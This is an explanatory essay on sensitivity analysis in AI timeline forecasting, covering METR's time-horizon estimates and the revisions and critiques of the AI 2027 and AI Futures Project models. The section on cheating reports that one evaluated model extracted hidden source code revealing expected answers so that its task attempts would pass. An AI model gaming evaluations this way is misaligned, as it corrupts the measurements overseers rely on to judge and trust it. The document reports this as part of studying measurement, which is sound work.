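Forecasters who rely on judgement often can't say how much each of their beliefs contributed to the final number. With a forecasting model, an analyst can find out by changing one input at a time, changing all the inputs together, or replacing the formula. A model can look robust under one of these methods and fragile under another.

### Changing one input, or all of them

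Suppose a capability arrives once the time horizon has doubled a certain number of times:

arrival time = doubling time × doublings needed

An analyst thinks the doubling time is either 4 or 6 months and the number of doublings needed is either 8 or 10. With the lower value of each, the capability arrives in 32 months. Raising only the doubling time adds 16 months, and raising only the number of doublings adds 8. Raising both adds 28 months, four more than the sum of the separate effects. Those four months are an interaction between the two inputs, which arises because the two extra doublings take longer when the doubling time is 6 months.

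Interactions can be much larger than this. A criminal group might attack hospitals only if an AI model is skilled enough and somebody has removed its safeguards. An analyst who starts with neither condition and adds each one separately will see no attack, and may conclude that neither matters.

The problem grows with the number of inputs, because a one-at-a-time analysis covers a smaller share of the possible combinations. With ten inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1 and starting at 0, every combination the analyst tests lies inside a ball that fills only 0.25% of the possible space. In a 2019 review, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues found that many published sensitivity analyses change one input at a time in models where this is misleading. The method is safe only when the effects of the inputs add up, and an analyst can't confirm that without changing some inputs together.

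### Dividing up the variance

When all the inputs vary at once, the analyst needs a way to divide the resulting spread between them. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For an input X and an output Y,

first-order index = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average output when X has one particular value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance that comes from differences between those averages. For the arrival-time model, with all four combinations equally likely, the outputs in months are:

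| Doubling time | 8 doublings | 10 doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | 40 | 36 |
| 6 months | 48 | 60 | 54 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The four outputs differ from the overall mean of 45 by 13, 5, 3 and 15, so the variance is 107. The averages for the two doubling times, 36 and 54, are each 9 away from 45, which gives a variance of 81 and a first-order index of 81/107, or 76%. The averages for the number of doublings are each 5 away, which gives a variance of 25 and an index of 25/107, or 23%. The remaining variance of 1 comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

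A second measure includes an input's interactions:

total index = E[Var(Y | every input except X)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the total index for an input X, the analyst fixes every input except X, averages the variance that remains, and divides it by the total variance. With 8 doublings, the outputs are 32 and 48, with a variance of 64. With 10, they are 40 and 60, with a variance of 100. The average is 82 and the total variance is 107, so the doubling time's total index is 77%. For the number of doublings it is 24%. The two add up to slightly more than 100% because both include the interaction between the inputs.

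The gap between the measures is much wider in the hospital example. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true, its first-order index is one third and its total index is two thirds.

Analysts can use the first-order index to choose what to research. Learning the true doubling time, for example, would remove 76% of the variance on average. The total index is more useful for simplifying the model, since fixing an input is safe only if its total index is close to zero. Both formulas, as given here, assume that the inputs vary independently.

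Neither index measures the effect of choosing a different formula. Ten doublings take 40 months if the doubling time stays at four months, but 26 months if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before. To measure that effect, the analyst has to build the alternative model and compare the results.

### Whether an assumption is true and whether it matters

Many models leave out a factor, such as any speeding up of the doublings, by setting it to zero. A statistical test checks whether the true value could plausibly be zero. In *Practical use of sensitivity in econometrics with an illustration to forecast combinations*, Magnus and Vasnev (2013) distinguish the question such a test addresses, "is it true", from the one a sensitivity analysis addresses, "does it matter". They had proved in earlier work that, under general conditions and in large samples, the common tests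 are statistically independent of their measure of sensitivity. A reassuring answer to one question therefore gives no reassurance about the other.

How much an effect changes a forecast is a separate question from whether the data can detect it. For example, an AI time horizon must double 13 times to grow from 15 minutes to 2,048 hours, about a working year. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 58.5 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, it takes about 44 months. A dozen noisy measurements might not be enough to distinguish a 5% shortening from none, yet it would bring the date forward by more than a year. With far more data, a test might clearly detect a shortening of 0.1% per doubling, which would move the date by only about eleven days.

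Magnus and Vasnev measure sensitivity as the slope of the answer where the omitted quantity is zero. In this example, the date moves about 3.5 months earlier for each percentage point of shortening. To judge whether the forecast is sensitive, the analyst chooses a worst case and a tolerable error in advance. If the worst case is 5 points and the tolerable error is six months, the forecast is sensitive when the slope exceeds 1.2 months per point, as it does here. The slope is only a local approximation. Extrapolating it to 5 points gives a date 17.6 months earlier, but the true figure is 14.7 months.

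Sensitivity can have no universal threshold like the 5% level in significance tests. Magnus and Vasnev point out that a change of one degree outdoors goes unnoticed, while a fraction of a degree can ruin a medical or chemical process. Similarly, a one-year shift in a forecast matters little to someone who expects a capability in the 2060s but a great deal to a government that needs eighteen months to prepare for it.

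A model with low sensitivity can still be a bad model. A flat line through scattered points is very stable but explains almost nothing. Magnus and Vasnev add that anyone trying to detect a crisis would prefer a model that reacts to even small signs of one. An AI early-warning model should therefore respond strongly to real changes in capability and weakly to the analyst's arbitrary choices. METR's time horizons, which many AI forecasts start from, respond to both.

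### METR's doubling times

METR gives AI agents about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares their success with how long each task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, explains that it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

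Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

Whether a model succeeds at a task depends on more than the task's length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Adding or removing a few tasks can therefore change a model's estimated horizon considerably.

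In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Trend fitted to models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
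| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures for 2019 onwards agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

An analyst could treat the starting date and the set of tasks as two inputs and calculate their indices. With only the four figures for starting dates in 2023 and 2024, the starting date explains 75% of the variance in doubling time, the set of tasks 23% and their interaction 2%. Including the figures for 2019 raises the starting date's share to 92% and cuts the tasks' share to 5%. METR's results are the same in both calculations, so the shares change only because the analyst has allowed a third starting date.

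The starting date of the trend has a large effect on forecasts. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working year takes seven doublings, or about 45 months on the trend since 2019, 30 on the trend since 2023 and 20 on the trend since 2024. A sensitivity analysis can't determine whether progress really sped up in 2024, but the breakpoint tests discussed later address that question.

### What changes one model's horizon

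In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this inflated the 50% horizon, because the collection has few very long tasks to constrain that end of the curve. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Later that month, METR (2026) published a sensitivity analysis of its method. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model, about 12 hours.

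| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to about 35% lower |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | 36% lower, but very uncertain |
| Correct the lengths and use only private tasks | 55% lower, at 5 hours 20 minutes |

If the last two corrections acted independently, making both would reduce the horizon to about 4 hours 35 minutes. The actual figure is higher, so the two corrections interact. Correcting the task lengths also brought the results from different curves closer together. Testing each choice separately and adding up the reductions would make the estimate seem more fragile than it is.

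In one sensitivity check, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed up the point where it crossed 50%. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

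METR considers the limited set of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, since using different tasks could often halve or double a recent model's horizon. One of the original time horizon study's main authors had already warned in a January note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

If the doubling time is right, an error in the level of the horizon has a fairly small effect on an arrival date. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of progress on the two faster trends. Even the 55% cut is three and a half to five months of progress. However, the March correction affected earlier models less than recent ones, so the doubling times calculated in January are probably a little too short as well.

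Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, changed the structure of the model. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in horizons as models passed through that range may have come from the scale rather than faster progress in ability.

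### When an AI system cheats on the test

The largest effect of any single choice came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
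|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Changing only the scoring rule raises the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress on METR's two faster trends. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR didn't regard any of the three results as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are unreliable under any scoring rule.

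The three ways of handling cheating attempts measure somewhat different things, so averaging their results would make little sense. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model does the task as instructed, whereas counting it as success measures whether the model reaches the required result by any route, which may matter more to someone worried about break-ins. Leaving the attempts out discards most of the evidence on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

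In the title of an update published on 20 November 2026, METR researchers claimed that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't judge any of the designs useful. The January revision showed that new tasks alone can change the doubling time, so an analyst should compare the same models on both sets of tasks before joining the new results to the old ones.

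Some critics think the kind of task is a problem as well as its length. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can mark automatically. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. If Naam's comparison is sound, replacing test tasks with everyday ones changes both the horizon's level and its growth rate, and no adjustment to METR's curve would show that.

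### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project supported it with a model that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and projected it forward to the horizon such a coder would need. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, set that horizon at ten years of work and a month and a half, respectively.

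They gave a weight of 40–45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed how strongly this assumption controls the result. If the first doubling takes T months, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

However large n becomes, the total never reaches 10 × T. With the forecasters' central value of 4.5 months for T, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of what AI can do today. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working year, excluding the model's assumed further speed-up from AI helping with research.

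| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58.5 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 220 months | 45 months |

An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do nothing, yet on the superexponential curve it is only 11 months behind. A Reddit user had already tried this starting value in the full model, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

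Lifland replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results. He was right about the median, which includes the runs with slower growth, and titotal was right about the superexponential runs and the most likely date. Whether a model is sensitive can therefore depend on which output the analyst looks at.

The project's fuller answer was that the test should have changed two inputs instead of one. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker AI system should start with much slower doublings. Extending the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives an initial doubling time of about 16 years, and getting back to 15 minutes takes about 160 years. This is a good defence against the nanosecond test, which combined a very weak AI system with the growth rate of a fairly capable one, but it doesn't show that the 10% rule is correct.

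A milder, more useful test changes the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 7.5 or 30, an error of a size that METR's measurements allow. The superexponential date then moves by little more than a month, compared with 4.5 months if the doubling time is constant. So within its plausible range, current ability has little influence on this part of the model, while the assumed shape of the curve has a great deal.

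The two sides also disagreed about whether that shape was justified. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that an AI system much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that reaching it with finite computing power requires growth that is eventually faster than exponential. The team also thought that very long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so learning those skills would help with many long tasks at once. It concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more weight.

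titotal objected that an infinite horizon, read literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The forecasters' own write-up had conceded that horizons might never become infinite, because METR grades AI systems on whether they succeed and not on whether they beat people. An AI system could outperform every human and still fail more often as tasks got longer. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The project agreed that many curves fit the data.

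titotal found a coding error by running the model backwards. The model assumed that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, but it implied a figure of about 0.6 for 2022, as though AI tools had once slowed researchers down. The cause was the way the code filled in the values between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when the figure would be 8.5. Halfway there, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06, while the intended formula gave 1.87. Changing the inputs could have shown that the forecast depended on this part of the code, but not that the code was wrong. A comparison with the past did show it.

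Correcting that error alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months. All the fixes, including others prompted by titotal, Peter Johnson (another critic) and the team's own checks, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid both critics $500 and has since replaced the model. It maintained that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, while titotal thought such a model would mainly make people overconfident. The size of the correction supports titotal's caution, but critics could find the error only because the team had published its code.

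### The ranges behind an index

A sensitivity index depends on the model and on the ranges chosen for its inputs. An input with no range has an index of zero, however important it is. The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, and titotal objected that it gave this 10% no uncertainty. Any index calculated from those simulations would therefore have been zero for that number. Yet the horizon reaches a working year in about 44 months if the reduction is 5%, and in 26 months if it is 15%. Lifland said that a quick trial with a range for this number had made little difference to the forecast, but that he might be mistaken.

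A sensitivity analysis can miss a threshold if it tests too narrow a range of values. In the more complex version of the model, the forecasters expected AI scores on a test of research engineering to level off at 2.0, and they needed to know when the score would pass 1.5. They tried upper limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the limit hardly affected the forecast. titotal replied that with a limit of 1.4, the score would never reach 1.5. The forecasters could reasonably say that 1.4 was too low, because they estimated the best human performance at 1.5 and expected AI to exceed it, but their check had not tested that assumption.

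Changing one input's range can reverse the ranking, even when every range is sensible. In the arrival-time model from the start of this section, arrival takes 8 or 10 doublings, and the doubling time averages five months. The table keeps these values and changes only how uncertain the analyst is about the doubling time.

| Possible doubling times | Variance from doubling time | Variance from number of doublings |
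|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7 months | 92% | 7% |
| 4 or 6 months | 76% | 23% |
| 4.8 or 5.2 months | 11% | 88% |

An analyst who learned more about the doubling time would move down this table. The number of doublings would come to dominate the forecast, even though the analyst had learned nothing new about it and its effect on the arrival date had not changed.

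## Whether repeating a sensitivity analysis can reveal a strengthening signal

An analyst could repeat a sensitivity analysis on each new version of a forecast and compare the results. A dangerous outcome might at first appear only under unusual assumptions, then under about half of the plausible ones, and later under most of them. The argument for repeating the analysis is that this pattern shows a signal growing stronger.

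The argument is attractive because many of the assumptions in an AI forecast can't be settled. Experts may disagree for years about what time horizon an AI system needs to replace programmers. If the outcome is expected soon whichever value they choose, a government can act without waiting for them to agree.

### Counting the assumptions that lead to an early date

In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether a capability will arrive within three years. The time horizon is 5 hours today, and she uses this formula:

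time left = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. She considers three doubling times and three target horizons, which gives nine combinations. Three months later the horizon has reached 12 hours, and she repeats the calculation. Each table cell gives the months left in the first run, then the second.

| Doubling time | Target of 1,000 hours | Target of 2,000 hours | Target of 6,000 hours |
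|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30.6, then 25.5 | 34.6, then 29.5 | 40.9, then 35.9 |
| 5.5 months | 42.0, then 35.1 | 47.5, then 40.6 | 56.3, then 49.3 |
| 7 months | 53.5, then 44.7 | 60.5, then 51.7 | 71.6, then 62.8 |

In the first run, two of the nine combinations put the capability within 36 months. In the second run, three months later, four do. The count doubled because the analyst measured 36 months from the date of the second run, which moved her deadline three months later. Only two combinations put the capability before her original deadline, now 33 months away, so the signal for that date has not strengthened.

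The evidence still got stronger. The horizon grew faster than it would have under any of the three doubling times, so the arrival date moved two to six months earlier for every combination. The count did not change because none of these dates crossed the original deadline. An analyst who repeats the exercise should therefore keep the deadline fixed and publish the dates as well as the count.

The count also depends on which assumptions she includes. If she drops the 7-month doubling time before the second run, two combinations out of six meet the original deadline instead of two out of nine, and the share rises from 22% to 33%. Dropping it is fair if new measurements have made a 7-month doubling time implausible, but the rise means much less if her colleagues have just stopped talking about it.

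### When a change between vintages counts as evidence

Repeatedly running a model on the same inputs adds no evidence about the world. The results may still vary a little, because most forecasting models use random draws. If 20% of 1,000 simulated futures contain the outcome, the share in a second set of 1,000 could easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower. The analyst can remove most of this variation by running many more simulations, or by using the same random draws for both vintages.

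She also needs to keep the model and the definition of the outcome the same. If she improves the model, the new forecast may be better, but its difference from the old one partly measures how wrong the old model was. When an input changes, she should ask why. A shorter doubling time can come from tests of new AI systems, a second look at old tests or a conversation with a colleague. Only new observations can show that something in the world has changed since the last vintage.

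Several methods may simultaneously point to an earlier date. As with warning indicators, their agreement adds little evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Finally, the model has to give the coming change a realistic probability. Suppose a capability is ten doublings away, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The capability will arrive in month 39. An analyst whose model allows only a constant doubling time measures the latest doubling correctly and projects it forward:

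| When she makes the forecast | Latest doubling time | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 months | Month 60 |
| After three doublings | 4.9 months | Month 50 |
| After six doublings | 3.5 months | Month 42 |

Each forecast uses new data and correct arithmetic, yet every predicted date is too late, and the next revision is predictable. Repeating the analysis reveals that the signal is strengthening, but it keeps underestimating how far the strengthening will go because the model cannot represent the speed-up. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a reason to check whether the model leaves something out.

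### Splitting a revision into its causes

When several inputs change at once, the analyst can work out how much each one contributed. In an illustrative example similar to changes the AI Futures Project made in April 2026, the current horizon rises from 5 to 12 hours over three months, and the doubling time falls from 5.5 to 4 months. The analyst also lowers the target from 6,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly from three working years to one. Together, these changes reduce the time left from 56.3 to 29.5 months.

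Suppose she makes the changes one at a time. Changing the current horizon first removes 6.9 months. She should have expected three of those months, because three months have passed and the old trend would have brought the horizon to 7.3 hours. The shorter doubling time then removes 13.4 months, and the lower target removes another 6.3.

These shares depend on the order in which she makes the two changes. Each doubling she removes saves 5.5 months if she removes it before changing the doubling time, but only 4 months if she removes it afterwards.

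| Order of the changes | Months from current horizon | Months from doubling time | Months from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, doubling time, target | 6.9 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Target, doubling time, horizon | 5.1 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Doubling time first | 5.1 | 15.3 | 6.3 |
| Doubling time last | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| Average of all six possible orders | 6.0 | 13.2 | 7.5 |

No single order is correct, but averaging over all of them is a reasonable convention. It also stops an analyst from choosing the order that makes the cause she favours look largest.

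The lower target is a judgement about what the capability requires, so it shouldn't count as faster progress. Without it, the time left would be 35.9 months. The old trend predicted that 53.3 months would be left by now, so the observations cut about 17 months from the expected time left.

Even that may be too much if one measurement changed both of the other inputs. If the horizon rose from 5 to 12 hours in three months, it doubled every 2.4 months. If the new system's true horizon is 8 hours, the doubling time was 4.4 months. One inflated test result would therefore make the current horizon look too high and the trend too steep.

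### Where the AI Futures Project's series starts

The AI Futures Project has published four relevant versions of its forecast, in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026. It explains its revisions in unusual detail, so outsiders can check whether each one came from data, judgement, the model or a new definition.

The date in the title of *AI 2027* is a poor baseline for the series. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said that 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

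Some readers took the title of AI 2027 as its forecast. When the December update appeared, one of them saw a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and lost some trust in the team. The AI Futures Project replied that when the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A published scenario is not the same as a forecaster's median, so comparing the two can make it look as though forecasters made a large revision when they did not.

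The next table follows one milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Vintage | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

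The first row uses the starting points the project gave in April. The December post gave 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland, and using those dates would make the first revision a few months larger. Small discrepancies like this are a good reason to save a dated copy of each version of a forecast.

### December 2025, when the model changed more than the evidence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's parameters, the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

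| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as staff | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay, part of the last row, came from seeing 80% time horizons grow more slowly than the team had expected. Most of the rest came from repairing or extending the model. For example, the old model left out the tendency of research to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The delay is also 3.25 years instead of five if the baseline is the version of the old model with a constant doubling time.

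The team made this revision because it had changed its mind about how AI progress works, not because AI had slowed down by five years' worth. An analyst would have been mostly mistaken to read it as good news about AI risk.

Kokotajlo also recorded expectations that readers could later check. He thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not. AI companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and he thought they couldn't keep up that pace. He said he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026.

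He added that he had private information and expected his next update to shorten his timelines. That expectation is hard to justify, because medians tend to drift later when nothing happens.

### April 2026, when one AI system changed several inputs

By April, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons:

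- The team switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks.
- It added results for new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought AC would need from three years to one.

The results for new systems fully count as observations. The larger set of tasks gives a better measurement, but it also changed the estimated horizons of systems that had been on sale for months. The shorter doubling times therefore come partly from new systems and partly from reanalysing old results. Cutting the requirement was a judgement, which Kokotajlo explained by how impressive he found Opus 4.6.

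Opus 4.6 therefore raised the forecast's current horizon, supported a faster trend and led Kokotajlo to believe that a lower target would be enough. These three changes are far from independent, though they don't necessarily double count the evidence, because a forecaster can learn things from using a system that its test score doesn't capture. METR's own checks had also shown how uncertain that system's horizon was.

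Under the simple formula, cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months. That would be a third to a half of Kokotajlo's revision. His actual model assumes that doublings get faster, so the true share is probably smaller.

The April revision is still fair evidence that the signal had strengthened. Kokotajlo had said in December what would shorten his timelines, and the fast trend then continued even though he had thought it more likely to slow. An analyst reading both forecasts could have concluded that AI coding was improving faster than a well-informed forecaster had expected, while doubting that new evidence accounted for the whole year-and-a-half revision.

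### August 2026, when three methods agreed

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods to the one based on time horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

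time left = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 today and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, so AC arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. The table changes one of these numbers at a time, using values the team also discussed.

| Assumption changed | Months until AC |
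|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |

Today's uplift from AI matters most, even though it is not a forecast. METR thought its study underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps. Kokotajlo chose a value between the METR and Anthropic estimates.

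The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. The team compared an uplift of 1.25 in one Anthropic survey with an uplift of 4 in another about seven months later. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Lifland and his colleagues argued that exaggeration by employees wouldn't distort the trend unless the exaggeration was growing. That is correct, but a change in who answers or in how analysts average the answers could also distort the trend.

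All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project called the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign", but said the team might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

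The agreement is less encouraging the more the methods have in common. Suppose each of the three methods gives a date that is typically off by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average of the three dates is typically off by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 11 months, so the second and third methods add very little.

The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three fed into one model with one set of assumptions about how quickly AI was improving. The methods could give different estimates of how good AI must become to reach AC, but if the field was speeding up more than the model allowed for, all three would predict AC too late.

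The headline forecast hardly changed in August, although several things behind it did. The team corrected an approximation that treated AI as not yet speeding up research at all, which had made AC look closer than it should have. The team also began to model the time needed to train a system before new methods can take effect, which slowed the later stages of the forecast. A forecast can therefore look stable because new evidence and corrections to the model have moved it in opposite directions.

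The definition changed as well. From August, the forecasts describe what would happen if AI progress went as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Before that, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed they did not. Some of the move from April to August may therefore come from the clearer definition.

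### November 2026, when the model was badly surprised

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably causing about 80% of the acceleration. They inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The calculation is roughly 80% of a 90% speedup, which is 72%. Speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistants can't easily increase.

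Less than three months earlier, the model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the team's most aggressive. None of the methods that agreed in August had predicted the speed-up.

The team also changed its main milestone from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been around the end of 2028. Now every member of the team thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

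The model simulates many possible futures, each with its own randomly drawn parameters. To get a new forecast, the team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in those. Fewer than 4% of the simulations reach that speed-up.

They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations. Research taste, in the table, means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

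| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model runs | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each ECI point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift as employees report it | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data, with the advantage of leaving the model and its parameter ranges as they were in August. Its weakness here is that it relies on the model's most extreme simulations. As an invented example, suppose the August probability of 4% was sound, and that an estimate like METR's is six times as likely when the speed-up really is that large as when it isn't. The probability then rises to only 20%, so someone who trusted the August model should have suspected that the measurement was too high.

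The team instead concluded that the model had been wrong. That conclusion is plausible, but it weakens the case for taking a date from the model's extreme runs. The simpler extrapolations are useful because they avoid some of the model's structure, although most rely on the same company's data from the same year.

The filtered forecast also depends on the speed-up earlier in the year. When the team kept only simulations that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, SAR arrived later. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If the speed-up in May was actually 1.4, the extra speed doubled every 7.4 months. METR's range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, is much wider than the gap between 1.2 and 1.4.

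### How the team explained the miss, and what critics said

Lifland and his colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They did infer that each additional ECI point has recently been adding more to AI's usefulness in research than it used to.

The model's history suggests looking at how much AI helps research before it can fully automate coding. The largest change in December reduced the model's estimate of that help, which moved the forecast by about two years. If METR is right, that help turned out to be the surprise eleven months later. The December correction may still have been justified, since the old model did contain mistakes, but fixing a known error that pushes a forecast one way can expose an unknown error that pushes it the other way.

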